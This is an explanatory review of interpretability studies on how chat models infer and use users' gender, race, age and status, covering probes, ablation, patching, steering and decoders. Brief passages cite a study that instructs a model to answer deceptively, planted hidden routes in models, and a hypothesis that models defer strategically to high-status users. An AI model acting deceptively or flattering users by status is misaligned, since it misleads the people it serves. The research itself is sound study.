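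A single emoji affected the gender probe more than any other edit, changing the predicted gender in 15 per cent of the relevant messages, always from male to female. More complex grammar raised the predicted education level, while typos and missing punctuation tended to lower it. Switching between American and British spelling had almost no effect. Luxury terms such as "five-star" changed the predicted socioeconomic category in 6 of 10 pairs, while budget terms such as "cheapest" changed it in only 1 of 16.

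These results show that the probe doesn't depend only on what people openly say about themselves. They don't show that it detects a representation of the user, because each edit changes the wording, and a word tally would react to many of the same edits. The post doesn't report how well a word tally would do on its own. If GPT-3.5 tended to add emojis when it played women, both a probe and a tally trained on its conversations would learn to treat emojis as a sign of a female user. The author repeated the experiment on three larger models and found that their probes responded to the edits in very similar ways, with rank correlations of about 0.9. Different networks may represent users in similar ways, but the agreement could also come from training the probes on similar conversations.

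Some of the probe's readings look like responses to words. It put the chance that a user was male at 0.94 for a neutral message, 0.996 for "as a dad of three" and only about 0.5 for "as a mum of three". In log-odds, the scale on which the probe adds up evidence, "dad" and "mum" moved the reading by equal amounts in opposite directions, but the starting point was already strongly male. A reader commenting on the post asked whether this starting point came from the probe or the network. The author then asked the network directly for the user's gender after a neutral message, and its answer was male 78 per cent of the time, so at least part of the bias seems to come from the network.

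The problem is harder to explain away when a message mentions somebody else. "My husband and I" made the user look slightly more male than "my wife and I" did, although "I have a husband" made the user look female. The author found that mentioning a brother, a sister or a gendered name also shifts the user's inferred gender towards that of the person mentioned. The sentence about George's friend was designed to expose this confusion, and the gender probe in this small model was prone to it. The author expects larger models to do better but did not test them.

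In a demonstration from *What gives you away*, a user asked how to stay calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight. Adding an emoji changed the gender reading from male to female, and the reply focused more on anxiety and offered more reassurance. When the author kept the emoji but steered the activations back towards male, the extra reassurance disappeared. This is a single example, and the gender direction may partly encode emotional tone, since emojis also moved the author's probe for mood.

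### What happens in real conversations

Role-played users and hand-built messages both contain many cues to the user's traits. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) instead studied people's ordinary conversations with a chatbot, using two collections. One has 8,011 conversations with participants from 75 countries, and the other has 26,521 with participants in India and the United States. The participants reported their own traits, and most did not mention them in conversation.

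Probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, beat the two baselines of guessing and always choosing the most common category, but only in some of the later layers and not by much. Neplenbroek and colleagues measured this with macro F1, a score out of 100 that gives rare categories as much weight as common ones. The best probes scored about 40 when distinguishing all the categories of a trait, and about 70 when distinguishing two categories of equal size, where guessing scores about 50. English proficiency was the easiest trait to detect. For education, the Gemma probe didn't beat the baselines in one of the collections.

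Asking a stronger model directly worked little better. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, guessed the traits of users in the first collection. It got gender right 58.6 per cent of the time, compared with 49.8 per cent for always choosing the most common answer. English proficiency was the only other trait on which it beat that baseline. It got education right 33 per cent of the time, no better than chance, and it overused answers such as "male" and "native speaker".

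These scores are far below the 94 to 98 per cent in the dashboard study. Neplenbroek and colleagues conclude that models struggle to infer who their users are from one ordinary conversation. They compared their probes with chance and with always guessing the most common category, but not with a classifier that only counts words, which might match even these modest scores.

However, a low probe score doesn't show what a network represents any better than a high one does. Garg points out that the headroom between floor and ceiling can shrink because the floor is high or because the ceiling is low. In the role-played conversations, the wording revealed so much that the floor was almost as high as the ceiling. In real conversations, the ceiling may be low, because a request for cafés in Pondicherry tells even a perfect reader little about the user's schooling. Garg demonstrated the effect with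 small transformers trained to combine the results of several studies. When the data became noisier, a probe's raw score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the share of the headroom that it recovered stayed at about 0.8. Nobody has estimated the ceiling for the real conversations, so their low scores could come from a network that infers little or from one that infers most of what the limited evidence allows.

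Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their probes to predict what users reported about themselves, so the probes would miss cases where the chat model has a definite but mistaken belief about the user. Finding such cases would require comparing the model's activations with the belief its responses reveal.

To test whether traits explain differences in advice, the same study also added questions about salaries, medical symptoms, benefits, law and politics to the end of each real conversation. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between demographic groups, the gap between the most distant groups averaged $342. Recommendations in individual conversations could differ by as much as $20,000. The topic of the conversation predicted these differences much better than the user's traits did. With Gemma, recommendations to two users who had discussed different topics differed by $1,677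 on average if the users belonged to the same group and $1,681 if they did not. For users who had discussed the same topic, the averages were $1,483 and $1,508.

Neplenbroek and colleagues take this as evidence that demographic inference is not the main cause of the differences. The argument is persuasive for gender and ethnicity but less so for wealth. Conversations about luxury travel raised the recommended salary, and conversations about tight budgets or looking for work lowered it, as would happen if the model had inferred how rich the user was. Neither collection recorded the participants' income, so the analysis could not separate an inference about wealth from a direct effect of the topic.

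### Different cues for the same trait

If a model had a single representation of a user's race, a name and a plain statement of race should both activate it and change the replies in similar ways. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested this on 14.8 million requests for advice about health, salaries and law. They signalled that a user was Black or White through a first name, African American English, an earlier conversation or an explicit note. They also asked each model to label the user as Black, White or unknown.

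Given an explicit note, Llama-3.1 8B identified Black users in 99.4 per cent of cases, GPT-5.2 in 99.3 per cent and OLMo-2 7B in 65.1 per cent. The models rarely identified them from indirect cues. When the cue was dialect, Llama answered "Black" 14.5 per cent of the time and GPT-5.2 9.7 per cent. When it was a first name, the rate was 5 to 11 per cent for Llama and 9 to 36 per cent for GPT-5.2, depending on the list of names. When it was an earlier conversation, the rate was below 2 per cent in every model.

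These figures seem to contradict Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, whose probes separated Black from White surnames almost perfectly. But the studies used different models and names, and they also measured different things. A probe gets a near-perfect ranking score if its reading is always closer to "Black" for Black-associated names than for White-associated ones, even if the difference is small. If Black-associated names raise a model's estimate that the user is Black from 2 per cent to 10 per cent, and White-associated names leave it at 2 per cent, the probe will rank every pair correctly, but the model will still answer "White" or "unknown" each time. Indirect cues may therefore have a consistent but small effect on the activations. Training may also make a model less willing to state someone's race, which would lower the figures based on its answers without affecting the activations.

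The study has no wording floor because it measures stated guesses, not a probe's accuracy. Tonneau and colleagues warn that such guesses are not direct evidence of internal representations. They also compared the advice itself, which does not depend on the guesses, and the results fit poorly with the idea of a single representation of race. For each cue, they recorded how answers shifted from those to the same prompt without a cue. The shifts depended more on how a prompt signalled race than on which race it signalled. The correlation between shifts was about 0.98 for Black and White users under the same cue, and about 0.66 for users of the same race under different cues.

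Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, found a milder version of this across seven models and six ways of conveying age, gender or race. Answers under different cues were strongly correlated overall, but the differences between groups changed with the cue and were larger when the cue was explicit. This study, too, compared only replies. It did not probe the models' internal representations or measure how much replies vary with wording alone.

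A regression by Tonneau and colleagues gives some support to the user model. In most combinations of model and task, the race that a model inferred predicted its advice, and in those cases inferred race had a larger effect than the race the researchers had meant to signal. But the reading level of the prompt, which is a property of the text, predicted the advice in every combination. OLMo-2 never labelled a user as Black on the basis of dialect, yet dialect changed its advice more than any other model's, by 4 to 8 per cent depending on the task. The network may have encoded something about these users that did not appear in its labels.

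## How to tell a representation that is used from one that is idle

Even if a probe beat the wording floor by a wide margin and established that a chatbot's activations carried the user's age, the chatbot might still reassure users of every age in the same way. Information can stay in the residual stream without any later layer using it, because an earlier stage of training put it there or because it accompanies something else the network needs. This idle user model would fit the template explanation, but not the strategic or responsive ones.

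### Information that a task never needed

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on a task that did not require a certain property, then probed for it. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help the networks choose an answer. Probes on these networks still distinguished past from present in 78 to 83 per cent of test sentences, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Networks trained on the same amount of text with mixed tenses gave almost identical results.

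Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When the networks started from random vectors instead, the probes' accuracy fell to between 61 and 63 per cent. Chatbots are also trained in stages. Pretraining favours encoding who is writing, and later training may leave that encoding in place whether or not the replies depend on it.

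A network can also pick up information from its task that it does not need. In another experiment, networks judged whether two strings began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter *c* at random into half of the strings, in places where it did not affect the answer, and a probe could still detect it well above chance. They conclude that a probe's failure can be more informative than its success, because a network cannot use information it does not contain.

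A probe may also learn the answers by itself instead of reading them from the model's representations. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word a random part of speech and kept it the same throughout, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. Training would not lead a language model to represent these labels, so a probe can score well only by memorising them. A probe with a hidden layer was right 97.3 per cent of the time on real parts of speech and 92.8 per cent on the random ones, while a linear probe scored 97.2 and 71.2 per cent. The gap between the two scores, which they call selectivity, was 4.5 points for the probe with a hidden layer and 26 for the linear one.

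Barez and colleagues still present this as the baseline for probes in their 2026 survey. But the baseline only checks that the probe is reading something from the activations. It does not test whether the network uses what the probe reads. Garg acknowledges that the wording floor does not test this either.

### Removing a property to see what changes

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether BERT, an early language model that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it, uses a property. They deleted the property and checked whether the model's behaviour changed. To do this, they trained a linear probe for the property, deleted the directions it relied on, and trained a new probe on what was left, repeating the process until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common answer. They then ran the rest of the model on the edited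 activations and counted how many words it still predicted correctly.

Deleting many directions may do damage whichever ones are chosen, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. The table gives accuracy in per cent for four of the six properties they tested.

| Property | Probe | Word prediction, unedited | Property removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
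| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

BERT relied on information about parts of speech. A probe could also read where phrases start with 85 per cent accuracy, but BERT did slightly better without that information. In the last row, removing grammatical relations meant deleting 738 directions. Deleting 738 random directions as a control did nearly as much harm, so most of the damage came from the size of the deletion.

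These figures come from tests in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 per cent, slightly more than the random deletion did. The same information can therefore be idle in one task and of some use in another. A user's status might affect salary advice but not apologies, so researchers have to test each behaviour separately.

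*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) replaces the repeated probes used for deletion with two newer techniques, which should remove the target information more precisely. It keeps a check from the original method, in which the researcher gives the deleted property back to the network and sees whether performance recovers. If it does not, the deletion also removed something else.

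In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in Google's chat model Gemma-2-9B. They instructed the model to answer factual questions deceptively with "True" or "False", and used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of simpler features. They ranked these features once by how closely each aligned with a probe for truth, and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

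Ablating features that ranked highly for both the probe and the answer changed up to 27 per cent of the answers, compared with about 6 per cent for features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1 per cent for random features. When the researchers repeated the test on resampled data, the first two figures were closer, at 10.5 and 5.9 per cent. The larger effect of the shared features is unsurprising, because they were chosen partly for their influence on the answer. It is more useful to know that ablating the probe-only features moved the probe's reading about five times as far as ablating the shared ones. An edit to a chat model's representation of its user could likewise look successful on a probe but barely affect the reply.

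### Dividing an effect between routes

Deletion can show that a network needs some information, but not how much of the difference between its replies to two users passes through that information. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used mediation analysis, a method from causal inference, to measure this. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly but also cause headaches, and the aspirin patients take for the headaches may affect the disease too. Mediation analysis separates the effect that runs through the aspirin from the rest. In a language model, the wording of the prompt corresponds to the drug, and a component such as a neuron corresponds to the aspirin.

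They gave GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, the words "The nurse said that". It put the probability of "he" as the next word at 3.1 per cent and of "she" at 22.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. To find how much of such a change runs through one component, they compared three quantities:

total effect = change in the output when the prompt changes

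indirect effect = change when the prompt stays the same, but the component takes the value it has under the new prompt

direct effect = change when the prompt changes, but the component keeps its old value

They expressed each change as a proportion of the original ratio, though plain differences work too. In a second set of sentences, which tested whom the model took a pronoun to refer to, intervening on 10 of the small model's 144 attention heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them. Direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect, because components can interact, but in GPT-2 they roughly did.

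### What each intervention proves

Steering can show that adding a direction changes the reply, but not that the direction explains any difference between users. As *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out, steering can act on part of the activations that has the same value for every possible input. Suppose that adding a direction makes a chatbot apologise more, but that the activations have the same value along that direction in every conversation. The direction then could not explain why the chatbot apologises more to one user than to another.

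A probe can rule this out by showing that the direction varies with the user. *Representation Without Control* (2026) therefore treats a probe combined with steering as a stricter test than either alone. Even then, the natural variation may be too small to affect the reply, and the change the researcher makes by steering may be much larger.

Ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on the information. It is less precise than patching, because an activation carries many kinds of information and deleting it may disturb any of them. Patching changes only what differs between two prompts, so a well-chosen pair can isolate the user's status from the language, the topic and the complaint. For the same reason, patching cannot show the effect of anything the prompts share, such as anger when both users are angry.

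*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the direction of the patch also matters. Copying an activation from a judge's run into a student's run tests whether it is sufficient to produce the judge's treatment, while copying the student's activation into the judge's run tests whether the original was necessary. The results can differ if, for example, the network apologises more only when two components both mark the user as a judge. Copying one of them into the student's run will then do nothing, but overwriting either one in the judge's run will remove the extra apologies. If either component is enough by itself, copying one will add the extra apologies, but overwriting one will not remove them.

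### When an edit changes the reply for the wrong reason

All these tests are easiest to interpret if the edited activations resemble ones the network could produce by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) showed that common methods often break this condition, and it mentions experiments that multiply features by as much as 15. Scaling a feature that much can trigger effects that never occur in normal operation. If a chatbot starts to grovel after a researcher pushes a status direction far beyond its natural range, that is weak evidence about how it treats real judges.

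Modest steering can also mislead. Grant and colleagues built a three-unit circuit that assigns an input to class A if the units' outputs sum to more than zero, and to class B otherwise. Natural inputs from class A activate the first or second unit, and no natural input activates the third. They steered two inputs from class B by adding the average difference between the two classes. Both switched to class A, but one did so only because the third unit had become active. Someone who looked only at the answers would have concluded that the edit worked through the units that natural class A inputs activate.

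Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied how to detect edits to a model's activations that work through a route the model doesn't otherwise use. They planted hidden routes in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The test prompts alone never activated these routes, and the researchers could switch the routes off to see which edits had depended on them. Simple measures of how far an edit moved the activations from natural ones did a poor job of identifying those edits. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the edits that succeeded through a planted route were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the other successful edits.

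A better check held the values of later units within the range seen in natural runs and measured how much of the edit's effect disappeared. This check became unreliable when a planted route kept each unit within its normal range and only the combination of values was unusual. Edits that researchers had optimised to succeed were especially likely to work through the planted routes.

The problem appears to be rare, but not absent, in models without planted routes. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful edits relied on individual units behaving unnaturally. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure reached about 30 per cent in one grammar test, where Liu and Chen had prevented the optimised edit from using the directions that normally carry the information.

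Even an edit within the natural range can change behavior through the wrong property. The retired judges in a researcher's data may write formally and ask about law, while the students write casually and ask about exams. The average difference between the groups would reflect tone and topic as well as status. Adding that difference might produce more apologies because it makes the conversation seem more formal, even if the network doesn't use the user's status.

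Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured side effects of this kind in BERT. An edit that makes "the boy" plural in "the boy with the keys" should not alter what the activations carry about "keys". They used separate probes to score how fully an edit changed its target (completeness) and how well it left the other property alone (which they also call selectivity, in a different sense from Hewitt and Liang's), then combined the two:

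reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but low completeness, so the formula gives it a low score. With every method, raising one of the two scores lowered the other, and no method was reliable in all layers. Switching a property to a different value was far more reliable than removing it. These results are a reason to change the model's representation of the user from student to judge instead of deleting status, and to use separate probes to check whether the edit also changed tone or topic.

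*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) makes such edits without a probe, because a probe may separate two values differently from the way the network does. The method adjusts the activations until one next word, such as "are", becomes more likely and another, such as "is", becomes less likely. It was more reliable than earlier methods on tests of grammar, but it would be a poor way to study apology, because an edit designed to make "sorry" more likely will tend to produce apologies whether or not the user's status normally affects them.

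### When the reply stays the same although the information matters

A network may hold a backup of what the researcher removes. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that after researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. Heimersheim and Nanda cite its estimate that the backup restored about 70 per cent of the lost effect. An ablation would then reveal only about 30 per cent of the component's normal effect, which a small study could easily miss.

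Information can also return after a deletion. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers could still recover it, with accuracy 6 to 13 points below normal. The method removes only what a linear probe can find, so later layers may have rebuilt the information from what was left.

Steering may also appear to have no effect because opposite effects cancel out. In one experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe read the truth perfectly from a model's activations, but small amounts of steering along the same direction had no detectable effect. The steering might have made some answers more truthful and others less so. The researchers therefore ran a version that set the sign of the steering for each trial according to the correct answer, which ruled out cancellation in that version only. Steering towards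 "judge" could similarly produce more apologies for factual errors and fewer for refusals, leaving the average unchanged.

Each method can fail in its own way, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than any single result. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) looks for cases where patching restores a behaviour, ablation destroys it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

### A worked example with invented numbers

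In this example, which uses invented figures, two users send a chat model the same complaint about a wrong date. One begins "I'm a retired judge" and the other "I'm a student". The model apologises in 52 per cent of its replies to the judge and 40 per cent to the student, so the total effect of the opening words is 12 percentage points.

A researcher has found a component of the activations that seems to represent the user's status. They run the student's message again, replacing only this component with its value from the judge's run. The model now apologises in 43 per cent of replies, up from 40, so the component accounts for 3 of the 12 points. If the effects are additive, the other 9 points come from elsewhere, such as a direct association between the word "judge" and formal replies, or a second copy of the user's status. The researcher can check this with the reverse patch, putting the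 student's value into the judge's run. That should lower the rate from 52 to about 49 per cent, and a much larger fall would suggest that the component works jointly with others.

The 3 points could also be chance. With 1,000 replies in each arm, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 1,000 + 0.43 × 0.57 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 points

With 1,000 replies in each arm, the component's effect is only about 1.4 standard errors from zero. If the component did nothing, a difference at least this large in either direction would turn up about one time in six. With 5,000 replies in each arm, the standard error falls to 1 point and the effect is about 3 standard errors from zero. Chance would produce such a difference about once in 400 tries. The total effect of 12 points is more than five standard errors from zero even with 1,000 replies. A study large enough to show that a chatbot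 treats two users differently may therefore be too small to show whether the user model is responsible.

The standard error covers only the randomness in replies to this one complaint, so the researcher would need to repeat the test on many complaints before generalising. They would also need to check that the component represents the user. If they take its value from a message that begins "My neighbour is a retired judge" and apologies rise just as much, the component probably represents the word "judge" or the topic rather than the user.

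If the 3 points remain after these checks, the network uses its user model when it apologises, and the template explanation cannot account for that part of the effect. If a large study finds no effect, and backup copies and cancellation do not explain the result, the user model is probably idle. The test does not distinguish the strategic explanation from the responsive one. The network might apologise more to a judge because it estimates that a judge will reward deference, or because people in its training text apologise more readily to judges.

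## Does editing the inferred user change the reply?

In the example of the judge and the student, the researcher copies one component between two nearly identical messages. Most published experiments on user models are less precise. Researchers push an open chatbot's activations towards a trait, such as "female" or "low income", and usually find that the replies then suit someone with that trait. It is less certain that the same mechanism shapes replies when nobody is editing the model. Few of these experiments measured how warm or apologetic the replies were.

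### Steering age, gender, education and status

The 2024 study *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* tested steering as well as probes. For each of its four traits, the researchers wrote 30 questions whose answers might reasonably depend on the user. One asked how to style hair for a formal event (gender), another asked for an explanation of supply and demand (education), and another asked how best to get from Los Angeles to Hawaii (socioeconomic status). A few questions hinted at the trait, such as one about staying independent "as I age".

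The researchers generated two replies to each question, steering Llama-2-Chat-13B towards opposite categories, such as older adult and adolescent. They steered it by adding a probe's weight vector to the residual stream in ten of the middle and later layers, repeating the edit for every token until the reply was complete. GPT-4 then saw both replies in random order and picked the one more targeted to, for example, a female user. The steering counted as successful if GPT-4 matched the replies to the right categories. Random guessing would be right half the time.

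| Trait | Success with control probes | Success with reading probes |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 100% | 90% |
| Gender | 93% | 80% |
| Education | 100% | 87% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 93% |

The reading probes were slightly better at classifying users but worse at steering. The researchers suggest that a large step along a reading probe's direction takes the activations outside the range seen in normal conversations.

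Some of the edits changed what the chatbot presented as fact. Without steering, it told the user travelling to Hawaii about both direct and connecting flights, but with the user's status set to low, it said there were no direct flights. Stronger steering towards high status led it to suggest more expensive cars and apartments. For a user with little schooling, the chatbot described DNA as a special book of instructions.

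The tone changed too. When the researchers used the control probe to raise the user's status, the chatbot answered a request for car brands with the greeting "Good day to you, sir/madam!" The reading probe also produced luxury brands but didn't change the original greeting. The researchers noticed similar shifts in how the chatbot addressed users when they edited the other traits, but did not score these shifts.

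High success rates on this test do not imply large effects. GPT-4 chose between two replies that the researchers had steered in opposite directions, so even a small but consistent difference would count as a success. The experiment compared two kinds of probe but did not compare either with random directions of the same size. The probes' directions may also represent more than the trait, because the probes learned them from role-played conversations. Garg found that vocabulary alone predicted the traits in those conversations about as well as the probes did.

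The researchers also gave 19 people a chatbot with a dashboard that showed what the model had inferred about them and let them change it. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model had classified him as female. The researchers saw several cases like this, in which the inference was wrong but matched the chatbot's behaviour. Three participants found that the answers became more detailed when they set their gender to male.

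### When stereotypes compete with what users say

A user can state a trait at the start of a conversation and then mention things the model associates with a different group. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) built 14,000 conversations to study this in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The simulated user first stated an age, gender, race or socioeconomic status, or gave no such information, and then asked for advice in six further rounds. The requests mentioned foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that were neutral or stereotypical of some group.

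The researchers trained probes only on the introductions, with an extra category for users who had given no information. They also appended an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the race of this user is", and checked which group was the model's most probable completion.

When the topics were neutral, the models mostly retained what the user had said. After six rounds, the stated socioeconomic status was still the most probable ending in at least 99 per cent of conversations with every model. The figure fell furthest for gender, to 69 per cent in Google's Gemma 2. The probes' accuracy was above 90 per cent for every trait in Llama 3.1, but fell to 67 per cent for age in OLMo 2.

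Stereotypical topics changed the probe's readings when users had not stated their identity. In Gemma, the probe classified users with stereotypically Asian interests as Asian in 98.8 per cent of conversations, compared with 7.4 per cent when the topics were neutral. The models rarely stated such assumptions when asked directly. When users asked for their own race or gender, for example, no model named the stereotyped group in more than 2 per cent of answers. But the assumptions could appear in replies to other requests. When a user asked for a story about attending a festival of their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

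Stereotypes sometimes outweighed what users said about themselves. In Gemma, the probe predicted the stereotyped group more often than the stated one for some groups, including users who had introduced themselves as White or non-binary. In Llama, it assigned the wrong gender in up to 38.6 per cent of conversations.

These shifts are hard to interpret from probes alone, because a probe may respond to the latest topic rather than to a change in the model's belief about the user. An informal experiment on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters has the same problem. Partway through each conversation, a user from a different age group took over. When the new user announced the change, an age probe switched to the new group almost immediately. Without an announcement, it usually took one or two more turns. The probe was trained on the dashboard study's role-played conversations, so it could have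 reacted just as fast to new vocabulary.

Steering gives better evidence that the readings matter. Neplenbroek and colleagues added the probe's direction for the group that the user had originally stated. After conversations full of conflicting stereotypes, that group was now the most probable completion in more than 77 per cent of cases, and in all cases for many groups. The models also mentioned the group more often when answering questions. Part of this effect may come from making the group's name a more likely word. With very strong steering, the answers broke down until they contained only that name.

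Steering towards "no information" was meant to stop the model from assuming anything about users who had said nothing about themselves, but it mostly failed. Answers to requests such as the festival story mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. The probe had learned to distinguish introductions that stated a trait from those that didn't, and adding that difference does not necessarily remove an assumption that came from six rounds of conversation about hobbies and food.

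### Comparing a decoder with the model's own assumptions

The man whom the chatbot offered dresses shows why a user's true traits can be the wrong standard for judging a probe. Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, used the model's revealed belief instead. To measure it, they add a follow-up request, such as the one about a driving licence, and generate several replies. A second language model, GPT-4.1-mini, then estimates which value of the trait each reply assumes. For each value *a*, such as "Japanese":

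revealed belief in *a* = average probability, over replies and orderings of the answer options, that the reply assumes *a*

The study has a test for each part of its definition of a user model. For consistency, what researchers read from the activations must match the revealed belief. For control, an edit that changes the reading must change the revealed belief in the same way. For instance, if a researcher changes the reading from "female" to "male", the model's advice about formal outfits should change too.

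The study read the activations using a method from *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024). The method trains a language model, called a decoder, to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations. A researcher can ask "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" without training a new probe for nationality.

Choi and colleagues started each decoder as a copy of the Llama 3.1 model it would read, using the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions. The training data covered 80 kinds of trait, from gender to how often someone exercises. Each example gave the model an instruction describing the user, followed by a question whose answer depended on the trait. They kept an example only if the reply revealed the intended belief with a higher probability than the model assigned to that belief without information about the user. The comparison mattered because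 the model makes some assumptions by default, such as that users are American. The decoder received only the activations at the user's question, so it could not read the description directly.

They then tested the decoder for the 8-billion-parameter model on real conversations with people who had reported their gender. The decoder matched the true gender in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 56 per cent for asking the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief in 73 per cent of cases, and predicted that belief better than a linear probe trained on people's true genders. A decoder like this can detect mistaken beliefs that the probes in Neplenbroek and colleagues' 2026 study would have missed.

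The 73 per cent figure covers only gender in the smaller model, because the researchers found no other usable follow-up requests for these conversations. When they asked for a story about the user, the main character was almost always female, whatever the conversation. They asked instead for a Wikipedia-style information box and an obituary, and kept only conversations in which both replies gave the user the same gender. The score would be less impressive if the model assumed one gender much more often than the other, or if the wording of the conversations predicted its assumption nearly as well.

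In the 70-billion-parameter model, the decoder identified users' true gender 47 per cent of the time. Asking the model directly was less accurate, at 26 per cent for open questions and 6 per cent for multiple choice. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking models for their beliefs may become less reliable as models become more capable.

### Decoders that can read a trait but not change it

For the control test, Choi and colleagues used descriptions in which people revealed their gender, country, occupation or religion without naming it. They wrote ten question-and-answer pairs that stated the desired trait, such as living in Lebanon. They adjusted the activations in 20 small steps to make the decoder give those answers, put the edited activations back into Llama, and asked it to fill in an information box about the user.

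One version of the decoder read the residual stream at a single middle layer, and another read it at every layer. Neither was clearly more accurate. After the edits, both classified the user as having the new trait, but only edits made through the all-layer version reliably changed what Llama wrote.

The researchers also varied what the decoder read and how they trained it:

| Decoder | Reading traits | Controlling replies |
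|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, all layers | Good | Good for most pairs of values |
| Residual stream, middle layer | About as good | Poor |
| Keys and values (used by attention), all layers | About as good | Poor |
| Training on more general questions | Almost perfect on the self-descriptions | Worse |
| Training without the filter for revealed beliefs | Similar or worse | Almost unchanged |

Reading from every layer is therefore not enough for control, and better reading does not guarantee better control. One explanation is that the edits are designed to change the decoder's answers, and they may do so through features that hardly affect Llama's replies. An edit at one layer also doesn't change the information that earlier layers have already passed to other positions in the text. Both explanations are guesses, since the experiment did not test them. In either case, an accurate dashboard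 would not necessarily let users control the model's replies.

The all-layer decoder was good at changing the trait in Llama's output, but for traits other than gender, its estimates followed the model's behaviour less closely during the edits.

Choi and colleagues then edited the model without using the decoder, to test whether the decoders would detect the change. They traced which neurons most influenced the country Llama entered in the information box, and selected 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. They increased these neurons' activity while Llama processed a self-description that suggested a different country, such as one from a person who eats kimchi stew every morning. The stronger the edit, the more likely Llama was to name the new country. The decoders' answers changed along with Llama's, although their training had not included this kind of edit. The middle-layer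 decoder did as well here as the all-layer one, so it can detect a change in the model's belief about the user, although it works poorly for causing one.

The neuron edits used fractions of values that each neuron reaches only about once in ten million tokens of ordinary text, so the stronger edits may fall outside the network's normal range. The edits also only added a nationality. Turning off the France neurons for a French user would test whether the model normally depends on them.

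Related tools may make it easier to see what a decoder relies on. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to translate a model's activations into a short list of readable concepts, then use the list to answer questions about the model's behaviour. A researcher could check whether a trait of the user appears on the list, but finding it there would not show that the trait caused the reply.

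### Compressing the user into 128 numbers

If reading and control can come apart, a method could train for both at once. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, did this with two copies of the same model, whose parameters stayed fixed. One copy reads a real conversation. The other sees only a multiple-choice question about the user, such as whether their income is low, middle or high. Two small matrices, **A** and **B**, connect the copies:

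user state = **A** × (activation after the conversation)

edited activation = (activation after the question) + **B** × (user state)

Training adjusts **A** and **B** until the second copy answers as the model would if given the conversation. The second copy gets information about the user only through the user state, a list of 128 numbers that is 1/32 the length of the original activation.

The method covered 13 attributes in three models. The attributes included gender, income and similar traits, as well as the user's emotional state, trust in AI, intent, and whether the user wanted the truth or only confirmation. To measure control, the researchers steered the model from one value of an attribute to another and counted how often its multiple-choice answer flipped. They compared steering with the user state to steering with the original activations and with random directions, using the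 best steering strength for each.

| Model | Probe score: original activation | Probe score: user state | Flips: original activation | Flips: user state | Flips: random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.70 | 0.67 | 21% | 78% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.72 | 0.68 | 38% | 51% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.70 | 0.66 | 21% | 44% | 15% |

The probe scores are macro F1, on a scale from 0 to 1. Compression lowered the score by at most 0.04, while the flip rate rose in every model, most of all in Llama. The researchers also tried replacing **B** with a random matrix of the same kind, but the trained version did better on 85 of 86 pairs of values in Llama, 62 in Qwen and 71 in OLMo. So both the content of the edit and where it enters the network matter.

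These flip rates are somewhat biased towards the new method because its matrices were trained to change multiple-choice answers about the user, which is also what the test measured. The original activations had no such training. The edits were also not very selective. In Llama, steering one attribute flipped the answers about the other twelve 37 per cent of the time on average.

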